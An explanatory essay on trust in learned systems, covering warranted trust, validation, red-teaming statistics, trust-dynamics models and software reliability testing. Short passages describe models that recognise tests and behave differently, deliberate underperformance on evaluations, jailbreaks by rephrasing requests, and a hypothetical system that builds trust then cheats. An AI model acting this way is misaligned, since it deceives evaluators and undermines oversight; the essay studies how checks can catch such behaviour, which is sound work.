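# Trust between people and learned systems: how validation and probing build it, and how it is measured

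## What it means to trust a learned system

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include spam filters, programs that mark possible fractures on X-rays, and the language models behind chatbots. People and institutions have to decide how far to rely on these systems. A radiologist decides whether to recheck scans the program has cleared. A company decides whether a new model is safe to release, and a regulator decides whether to believe the company. Researchers who study trust in learned systems ask what evidence should settle such decisions and how good the evidence people actually use is.

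### Why reading the code does not settle it

In *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) write a learned model as a function, y = f<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and y is the output, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". The symbol θ represents a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest kind of training, an algorithm runs the model on an example with a known answer, uses a "loss function" to measure how far the output is from that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this for all the training examples, usually many times.

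A programmer can read the code of a learned system that examines images of bones. The code contains instructions to multiply, add and pass the results to the next layer, and nothing about bones. Two hospitals could train identical code on different archives and get different answers for the same patient, because the weights would differ. Anyone with access can print the weights, but in a modern model they are millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers of an image model might detect edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine them into faces or objects, and training finds these features without anyone coding them. The same report lists poor understanding of models' inner workings among the main technical obstacles to managing their risks.

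Some learned systems are small enough to read in full, but reading one is not enough to tell how often it will err in a new setting. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, a study of two hospitals, used a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of items from doctors' notes, diagnosis codes and medications. The model's weights fit in a table, yet it did significantly better when trained on Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's records and tested on Mass General's than the other way round. The weights show which inputs count, but the error rate at a new hospital also depends on that hospital's patients and paperwork, which are not in the model.

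### Trust is trust in a contract

Mayer and colleagues (1995) defined trust between people as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. This definition is a common starting point, and Miller (2022) applies it to machines in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*

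*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) adds that such trust is always trust in a system to keep a particular contract. A contract is any expectation, stated or tacit, about what the system will do, such as "find the fractures", "do no worse for one ethnic group than for another" or "keep patients' data private". Context is part of the contract. On this definition, a person trusts a model to keep a contract if they perceive it as capable of doing so and accept vulnerability to what it does. Trust therefore requires risk, and an experimenter learns nothing about it by asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task whose answer they already know.

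*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers six models that researchers had tested both on data from the development setting and on independent data. All six did worse on the independent data. The drops were mostly slight, and the largest were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. One of the six, a fracture classifier trained on younger patients, had sharply lower specificity on an older cohort. Doctors at a hospital that treats mostly young accident victims may have excellent grounds to trust such a program's alarms, but at a hospital that treats the elderly, the same program would flag many bones that are not broken. Whether the program is trustworthy therefore depends on what it is used for and on which patients.

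*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes this loss of performance to differences in disease prevalence, referral patterns, treatment and coding habits, scanners, laboratory assays and record systems, and treats it as expected. But performance doesn't always fall. *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test* trained models on blood-clotting tests from eight hospitals and tried them on two others, where their scores went up. The study sampled equal numbers of positive and negative cases, which removed differences in prevalence from the comparison. The doctors at hospital B cannot know in advance whether a model will perform worse or better there.

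A contract can also require accuracy on only some cases. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right half the time. If an explanation shows the user that it is mostly right about one recognisable group of cases and mostly wrong about the rest, the user can sensibly trust it on that group, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

### Trustworthiness, reliance and warranted trust

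Trustworthiness, in this vocabulary, is the system's actual ability to keep the contract. Trust is the person's attitude toward the system, and trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other.

Policy documents use "trustworthiness" to mean more than reliable performance. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), the European tradition also includes transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight, and the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, sorted the definitions it found into seven themes and concluded that the term is contested. The disagreement is smaller if we treat the European requirements as a list of contracts worth having, as Jacovi and colleagues do. A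 system can then be trustworthy on accuracy but not on privacy. Such specific claims are more useful in practice because they can be proved wrong.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as an attitude, a general impression of the system, and reliance as behaviour, seen each time the user accepts or rejects a piece of advice. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" differently, for our dealings with things to which we attribute no intentions, such as a stool we expect to bear our weight.

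People can rely on what they do not trust, most obviously when they have no alternative. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers had students think aloud about answers from AI systems and from human experts, and then interviewed them. The students trusted the AI less but relied on it more, which the researchers attributed to social barriers to asking a person. Such interviews can show that this happens, but not how often. Still, the finding means that a survey of trust and a count of accepted advice can give opposite results.

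Ferrario and Loi (2022), writing about medical AI, draw on an account in which trusting something means relying on it without monitoring it. This fits the radiologist well. When she stops re-reading the scans that the program has cleared, she starts to save time but also becomes exposed to its mistakes.

Whether she ought to stop depends on whether her trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to imagine changing the system's real capacity to keep the contract and ask whether the person's trust would change too. Their example is a program with an attractive interface. The interface may well accompany an accurate model because a large budget paid for both. But a doctor who trusts the program because of its interface would trust it just as much if its accuracy collapsed. Her trust is unwarranted even while the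 program is good, and it becomes a problem when an update breaks the model but leaves the interface unchanged.

Distrust can also be warranted or unwarranted. The doctors at hospital B who distrust the fracture program are right to do so, because it does badly on their patients. Miller concludes that the aim should be to avoid both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, rather than to raise trust as such. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to leave a good one unused.

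### Validation and probing

A system's trustworthiness can cause a person to trust it only if evidence of that trustworthiness reaches the person. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence, using a human doctor as an example. Patients may trust her because she has a long history of correct diagnoses, which is extrinsic evidence, from behaviour, or because she can cite respectable studies for her conclusion, which is intrinsic evidence, from the reasoning itself. Intrinsic evidence only works on someone who already has a view of what good reasoning looks like, and a layman shown the full logic of an expert system may learn nothing from it.

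People gather evidence about a system through validation and probing. Validation checks the system against cases with known right answers or against stated requirements. For the fracture program, this means running a thousand X-rays whose diagnosis is certain and counting the errors. Probing examines a system to learn what ordinary use would not show. Behavioural probing does this with chosen inputs. For example, a tester covers the hospital's stamp in the corner of the image and checks whether the program's output changes. Internal probing examines the activity inside the model. A simple tool for this is the linear probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from that activity, such as which hospital's scanner made the image. If the probe succeeds, the information is present inside the model, though the model may not use it.

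Red-teaming is behavioural probing on a larger scale, in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams, unlike fixed test sets, can adapt to the system they are testing. The report also warns that a search that finds no risk does not show that the risk is low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources.

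### Who might work against the check

At the two hospitals nobody is trying to fool anyone. Elsewhere somebody, or something, may be, and it matters a good deal who.

Average performance does not show whether a system will withstand an attacker, who chooses the inputs and will look for the rare one on which it fails. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such attacks on language models have become harder, but users still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

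A supplier gains if its system passes a test. It may know the test, and it may be able to show the examiner something other than what its customers get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses an auditor who checks a platform's model for fairness when the platform may manipulate the model for the audit. The auditor has a set of labelled examples and raises an alarm if the platform's answers differ too much from the labels. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest model never differs that much, so the audit's quality depends on how often it catches a manipulated one. If the auditor's examples are perfectly fair, the audit never catches one, because a model manipulated to look fair matches what the auditor expects.

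A system may act differently when it is being tested, even if no outsider has arranged for it to do so. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common since early 2025 for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

A check that catches unintentional errors well can be nearly useless in any of these settings. Its success against one adversary also doesn't show that it will work against another. Keeping the test questions secret, for example, makes it harder for a supplier to train on them but does nothing about a model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test.

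### What a passed check is worth

Jacovi and colleagues hold evaluations to a strict standard: a system should be able to pass only if it can keep the contract. Few real checks meet it, and the useful question is by how much a given check falls short. Probability theory has an exact answer, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety tests. (Kaur works at the research lab of a security vendor, and presents the mathematics as elementary, which it is.) The rule is

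posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds, before the check, that the system has the flaw. If the system passes, the likelihood ratio is the chance that a flawed system passes divided by the chance that a sound system passes. The posterior odds are the odds one should give to the flaw after the check.

Suppose that 10% of systems have a certain flaw and that sound systems always pass. The prior odds are 1 to 9. Call the chance that the check reveals the flaw, in a system that has it, the detection rate. With a detection rate of 50%, half the flawed systems pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the odds after a pass are 1 to 18, a chance of about 5.3%. It may be easier to count heads among 1,000 systems, of which 100 have the flaw:

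| Detection rate | Flawed systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 995 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.55% |

All three checks produce the same certificate, but a pass is stronger evidence when the check is more likely to fail a bad system. Passing the weakest check should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the system is bad from 10% to 9.5%, while passing the strongest should lower it from 10% to about 0.6%.

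A check's power to detect a flaw depends as much on the flaw as on the check. Kaur considers a set of 520 test prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, it has a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without one. At one in a thousand the chance is 59.4%, and at one in ten thousand it is 94.9%. The same test therefore detects the most common of these flaws more than 99% of the time and the rarest about 5% of the time.

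Measured detection rates vary just as widely. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a statistical check for deliberate underperformance, which flags models whose pattern of answers differs from that of genuine ones. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of 171 genuine models, the check caught 10 of 11 runs in which the underperformance was targeted, but only 2 of 11 in which it was uniform. The numbers of runs are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. *CleanScore* (2026) examines an audit for models that do better on the published form of a test than they should, by planting advantages of known size and counting how often the audit detected them. With 100 source questions, it never detected an advantage of ten points or less, and it detected one of twenty points 4% of the time, so passing the audit with that many questions is little reassurance. Audits of this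 sort often report only whether a result is statistically significant. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) objects that a valid significance test does not tell the reader how much contamination (test questions in the training data) the audit could have found.

Real checks also sometimes fail sound systems, which further reduces the value of a pass. Kaur gives illustrative figures for a red-team campaign that finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, and the worked example's 10% probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 1.2%. A campaign that finds harm in 90% of both groups detects unsafe models just as often, but when it finds nothing, the probability stays at 10%.

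Kaur's rule is to release a system when the odds of a flaw are below one divided by the loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from a needless delay. With a loss ratio of 100, the odds must be below 1 to 100. If someone starts with odds of 1 to 9 and sound systems always pass the test, the test must catch more than 91% of flawed systems to bring the odds that low. If they start with even odds, it must catch more than 99%.

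Passing several checks helps, because their likelihood ratios multiply, but only if the checks are independent. In Kaur's accounting, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. The problem is more serious when a model follows one policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, because more tests of a kind it recognises then add little evidence.

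Using the rule requires knowing the test's detection rate, which can be found by running the test on a positive control, a reference model known to have the flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the flaw in them. Even a reported rate may overstate how well the test works if the model under examination recognises the test and the reference model did not.

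There are six views on where to find strong enough evidence to trust a learned system. One is that trust should grow through use, as people learn where the system succeeds and where it fails. Others think a good record on enough representative test cases is sufficient. Some disagree with both and say a system earns trust only by surviving a determined search for its failures. A fourth view is that behaviour can mislead, so the evidence has to include how the model arrives at its answers. A more radical proposal is for the system to supply, with each answer, a proof that a simple checker can verify, so that nobody needs to trust the system. Finally, some writers place trust in the developers, auditors and regulators who must answer for the system when it fails.

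## The view that trust should grow from experience of use

Human-factors researchers study how people work with machines such as autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. They hold that operators learn when to rely on a machine by working with it, and that designers should help them learn, so that trust ends up matching the machine's ability. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gathered the evidence for this view and started from cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

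A radiologist who has used a fracture program for a year may know things about it that its developer does not, because she has seen it work on her own hospital's patients and scanners, which the developer's test data may not resemble. If she has learned that it is good on wrists and poor on elderly patients' hips, she can accept its advice on wrists and recheck the hips. Her trust is warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, since it comes from the program's performance. Some evidence suggests that people's trust can be this specific. In experiments that Lee and See review, operators lost trust in a controller that developed a fault but kept trusting similar controllers that worked independently of it.

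### Where trust starts

In 1987 and 1994 Bonnie Muir argued that trust in a machine grows in stages, much as psychologists had said it does between romantic partners. A new user bases her trust on predictability, or how well she can anticipate what the machine will do. After longer use she comes to see it as dependable, which is a judgement about the machine as a whole rather than single actions. Finally she has faith in it, a general confidence that extends to situations where she has not yet seen it work.

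In 1996, Muir and Neville Moray tested the idea on a simulated pasteurisation plant and found the reverse order, with faith mattering first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they used it, so their early trust rested on that description. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* is a plan to repeat the experiment, based on the hypothesis that lay users generally begin with faith. Similarly, people usually hear what a chatbot is for long before they know how often it is wrong.

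Lee and See replaced the stages with three kinds of information, any of which can come first. Performance is what the machine does, including its record of success. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it for that. Trust based on only one of these can be fragile.

Process is the hardest of the three to convey for a learned system. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) had 15 people work for 60 to 90 minutes with a program that learns to label passages of an interview transcript, and asked them at intervals how far they trusted it. Trust rose and then fell back to its starting level among people who saw explanations of the program's choices. It declined among those who saw no explanations, and they complained that they could not tell how the program decided. The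 groups were small and their overall trust did not differ significantly, but a single questionnaire at the end would not have shown the rise and fall.

### A model of changing trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the growth of trust into arithmetic. Their model describes a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a Beta distribution, a probability curve with two parameters, α and β. The predicted level of trust is the average of the curve:

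trust = α / (α + β).

Each success the person sees adds a fixed amount, w<sub>s</sub>, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w<sub>f</sub>, to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expected beforehand, as if they had already seen some successes and failures.

Suppose a doctor starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure, so α and β are both 1 and her trust is 0.5. She then sees the program get eight cases right and two wrong. If every case counts as 1, α becomes 9, β becomes 3, and her trust rises to 9/12, or 0.75. If each failure counts three times as much as a success, β becomes 1 + 6 = 7, and her trust rises only to 9/16, or about 0.56.

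More experience does not remove the difference. As cases accumulate, the starting values stop mattering and trust settles at

r·w<sub>s</sub> / (r·w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r)·w<sub>f</sub>),

where r is the share of cases the system gets right. For a program that is right 80% of the time, a doctor who weighs all cases equally ends at 0.80, and one who counts failures three times ends at 0.57, however many years she uses it. She need not be making a mistake. If a missed fracture does far more harm than a correct reading does good, she has reason to be warier than the success rate alone suggests. But nobody should read her trust as an estimate of the program's accuracy.

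Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures with the help of an imperfect automatic detector. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given a participant's first ten ratings and one in ten after that, the model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. For most participants, failures did affect trust more than successes did. But the model was a poor fit for "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout.

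### Early errors and repair

In this model the order of events does not affect the final figure. Two failures followed by eight successes give the same 0.75 as eight successes followed by two failures. The experiments that Lee and See review suggest that order does matter to people. Those who first used an automated system while it was unreliable continued to trust it less after it improved, whereas trust held up better when a good system got worse. This may be partly because people stop using a system they distrust and so never see it improve. This is a particular problem with machines that act, such as a pump controller, because an operator who takes over by hand can no longer watch the controller work. Trust in a program that only marks X-rays should be easier to regain, since a doctor who ignores the marks still sees them.

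Trust falls and recovers gradually after a fault, and in one experiment it did not recover fully even though the machine did. The predictability of a fault matters as much as its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with erratic effects reduced trust more than a large constant error, and that people who knew about a fault in advance kept relying on the faulty machine, presumably because they could work around it. Telling users exactly where a system fails may therefore restore trust more effectively than reassuring them.

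Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could detect an unexpected fall in its owner's trust and respond with a strategy to win it back. If trust should match ability, this is worth doing only when the owner has become too wary or someone has fixed the robot, because otherwise she goes back to relying on a faulty robot.

All the experiments in Lee and See's review predate 2004, and many concern factory controllers, navigation aids and alarms. A language model has something like the erratic fault when it answers a question correctly but gets it wrong after the user rephrases it. Only newer experiments can test whether users react to this in the same way.

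### Users' own checks

Users can look for errors instead of waiting for them to turn up. Lee and See describe operators who knowingly let performance suffer for a while to learn how a machine behaves. Anyone can easily test a chatbot by asking about their own profession or home town.

Even one wrong answer to such a question is useful, because it reveals a kind of question on which the system fails. Right answers reveal less, because a system that errs independently on one such question in ten still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. A more basic difficulty is that people mostly consult a system about things they do not know. A lawyer who finds a chatbot reliable on her own field of law has learned little about how it does on an obscure foreign statute. Spot checks are most useful when the known cases resemble the unknown ones. For example, the radiologist could mix some of last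 year's X-rays, whose diagnoses later treatment has confirmed, with today's.

Checking a system against one's own knowledge also fails when the system is better than the user. *Whether to trust* (Frame, Coulthard and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a breast-cancer model that outperformed a team of radiologists. If the radiologists had judged the model by their own expectations, they would have marked it wrong in the cases where it was right and they were wrong. Frame and colleagues call following a model in such cases a "leap of faith", and they built a sleep-advice system that shows users how large the leap is.

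Ten healthy adults aged 40 to 55 tried the system in a three-month pilot. They began by checking the data it had collected about them, such as caffeine intake and bedroom temperature, against their own impressions. When a measure was unfamiliar, they varied their behaviour to see how the chart changed. After at least a month of data, the system rated possible changes to their habits in two ways. Rules approved by sleep experts rated each change by how far the person was from good practice, and a model trained on that person's data rated it by how much it seemed to affect their sleep. A grid displayed both ratings, so users could see where following the model meant going beyond the experts' rules.

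Participants chose up to three changes, besides allowing themselves enough time in bed, and tried to keep to them for a month. Only two of the ten chose changes that the model rated higher, on average, than the rules did. Yet the model was the better guide. Its ratings of the changes people made accounted for 76% of the variation in how much their total sleep improved, and 54% for deep, slow-wave sleep. With ten people, one or two unusual sleepers can produce much of a correlation like this. Frame and colleagues describe no control group, and they acknowledge that the placebo effect may be considerable. Participants, who all had university degrees, also spent a lot of time on the checking, and Frame and colleagues think the method may suit professionals who use such advice often.

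### Where experience misleads

Users mostly encounter ordinary cases, so a rare flaw can go unseen through hundreds of uses as easily as through the test prompts in Kaur's example. Users may also overlook errors that do occur. Guo and Yang's model assumes that the user learns immediately whether the system succeeded, which they list as a limitation. If the radiologist has stopped rechecking scans that the program clears, a fracture it misses looks to her like another success and raises her trust.

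Lee and See review experiments on monitoring that suggest a similar cycle. People doing several tasks at once tended to miss the failures of highly reliable automation, while people whose only task was to watch it caught almost all of them. The lapses also occurred among experienced pilots and when faults were infrequent, so practice alone does not prevent them. In one study, people detected substantially more failures after taking the automated task back for ten minutes.

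An update can make what users have correctly learned about a system untrue. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who has learned over a year that a 95% accurate program is right about elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it in those cases.

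Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on paid online workers, who used an AI system's advice to judge whether objects were defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. A worker could also decline the advice and have the answer computed, which earned nothing. The system was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where the system erred, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the remaining errors were among the old ones, such as small blue squares. If the update introduced new errors, they did worse than with no update, even though accepting everything would now have earned an average of one cent per object.

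Developers can measure this danger before they release an update. Bansal and colleagues define compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models to predict deaths in hospital, repeat offending and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model always performed better, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss could raise compatibility somewhat without losing much accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted the loss to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

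Experience gives least protection against someone who wants to win trust and then abuse it. Suppose a supplier's system performs perfectly on a hundred small tasks and cheats on the first large one. In the Beta model, a user whose trust started at 0.5 has reached 101/102, or 0.99, after the small tasks, so her trust is highest just before the system cheats. Even if she notices the failure and counts it three times, her trust falls only to 101/105, or 0.96. Guo and Yang assume that a system's ability stays the same across all interactions, which is false of a system whose behaviour changes with the stakes. Lee and See remark that a person may act in a trustworthy way to win a favourable response, and that relations with machines lack this symmetry. But the people who supply the machine know very well how their customers see them. More small tasks would not help the user, but she could cap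 what she entrusts to the system whatever its record, or look for another kind of evidence.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) objects to calibrated trust as a general aim. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about distances, but she also needed to ask whether to press on, wait for the fog to clear or turn back.

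Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, in which some are unknown or unknowable. Calibrating trust requires a settled question, a fixed standard and correct answers against which to score the advice. Large-world decisions may offer none of these, and the AI may even change what the user wants. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help people work out their goals and options before they choose. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems but object that researchers have extended it to other problems without examining its assumptions. A more formal definition would not satisfy them, because existing formal definitions assume known utilities and an optimal benchmark.

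A defender of calibration can reply that the hiker trusted the tool for the wrong purpose, since it was reliable about distance and she relied on it for safety. Lee and See already allow for this, because they want trust to be specific to a system's functions and to change with the situation. Giving the AI a larger role does not remove the problem either. If it helps the hiker list her options, she still has to decide how far to trust it not to have left one out. Lee and See also thought that trust guides people when unanticipated situations make a full understanding impractical, and those conditions hardly describe a small world.

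The reply supports calibrated trust as an aim better than it supports experience as a way of reaching it. The radiologist can learn how far to trust her fracture program because later treatment often shows whether it was right. But the hiker never finds out what would have happened on the other path, and neither does someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers, however often she uses it.

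## The view that a good test record is enough

Validation tests a system on cases whose answers are already known, so it does not depend on users finding out later whether the system was right. Some writers hold that a good record on enough such cases justifies trust, even if nobody can explain how the system reaches its answers.

People who hold this view often compare learned systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Another trial gave high-dose beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and researchers stopped it early because those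 taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often. If plausible explanations fail this often, a hospital that picks a less accurate program because its doctors can follow the reasoning may be harming patients.

The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard. Regulators approve a drug for stated conditions, after trials that measure what happens to patients. A fracture program would need to be tested on the kind of patients it will serve and compared with the doctors it is meant to help. Ideally, a trial would also measure whether patients do better when doctors use it.

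### Reliabilism

The philosophical version of this view is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable machine makes a good espresso, the next cup will probably be good too, which doesn't follow if a bad machine makes a good cup by luck.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations and call this view computational reliabilism. A simulation has too many steps for a person to check. They argue that scientists may still believe its results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

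Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show it. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists care whether their checks are any good. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, agreement between models built in different ways, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own. Anyone who relies on one of these sources must be able to give reasons for thinking it is reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

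*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) extends the account to medical AI, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general. But verification does not fully carry over from simulations to learned systems. Verifying a simulation means checking that the program correctly solves equations that scientists have written down. Nobody has written down equations for what a fracture looks like, so the case for trusting a learned system rests mostly on validation and the record of use. How much validation can show is a statistical question.

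### How many cases a test needs

Developers usually keep some labelled cases out of training and test the finished model on those. This test, called held-out validation, matters because a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them.

Let p be the model's true error rate on the cases it will meet, and let p̂ be the error rate in a test of n cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by a margin ε or more:

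P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, which requires n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 cases. This number doesn't depend on the model's size or how it works, which is why the result suits reliabilists. At the same confidence, a test on a thousand X-rays leaves a margin of 4.3 points, and narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point takes about 1.8 million cases.

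The inequality applies to one model chosen before the test. If a developer runs 100 versions on the same cases and releases the one with the best score, that score will probably be too high, because it is partly due to luck. To be 95% confident that all 100 scores are within one percentage point of their true values, the developer needs about 41,500 cases.

An accurate average can also hide a bad result for a small group. If one X-ray in twenty shows an elderly patient's hip, a test of 18,400 X-rays includes only 920 of these hips, and the margin of error for them is about 4.5 percentage points.

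### When a test finds no failures

When failures are rare and serious, testers often hope to see none. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is because a system that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> chance of passing all n, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For example, after 3,000 X-rays without a missed fracture, the bound is about one miss in 1,000.

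Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013 American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its makers would need

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Here 95% confidence means that cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without killing anyone.

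The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. By the same kind of calculation, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock find that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and about 96 deaths would be expected over that distance. Less serious failures are much easier to measure because they are more common. A few million miles would be enough to compare rates of injuries or crashes.

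A company with 2,500 cars could cover 275 million miles in six months, but the public would then be part of the test. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show before release that the cars are safe enough.

The answer also depends on the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock's human death rate includes motorcycles, which have about 20 times the overall rate. Excluding them lowers the human rate and so sets a stricter standard for self-driving cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to an engineering mailing list, criticises comparisons between cars in low-risk conditions and averages that include high-risk ones. It adds that a good net failure rate is only part of safety, since people also object to negligent driving and to shifting risk from one group to another.

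### Very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. Suppose a flight-control program must fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish such rates, and it rejects two ways around the problem.

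One way to avoid billions of hours of testing is to have separate teams write two versions of the program, so that the aircraft is in danger only if both fail at once. If each version fails once in 31,600 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each version to that standard takes about 95,000 hours, or six weeks on 100 machines. But the failures may not be independent, because both teams might misread the same line of the specification. If even 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, joint failures are over 300 times as frequent as the target. Ruling this out by experiment requires watching for joint failures, which again takes billions of hours.

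The other way is to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the failures of a program whose makers fix each fault as it appears. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tried several on 51 months of reports from the self-driving car company Waymo, covering 528 "disengagements", in which a human driver took over. The models' predictions differed at first, but after a correction for past errors, the best predicted a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts are useful for planning tests, but they can't support a claim of very high safety, because the latest update may have made the car much worse, and the forecast wouldn't reflect that until the next failure.

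Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot demonstrate very high reliability. Suppose an assessor initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. If the program then runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another n without failing is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, so a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of lasting another 10,000.

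The limit applies to extreme targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Doctors using the fracture program might accept one miss in 1,000, and verifying that rate would take a large but feasible test.

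### Adding what is known beforehand

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. For example, a self-driving car may have a simple emergency-stop system that has no learned parts and that its makers have checked thoroughly. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so the assessor has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and when failures are very rare, those assumptions can determine the result.

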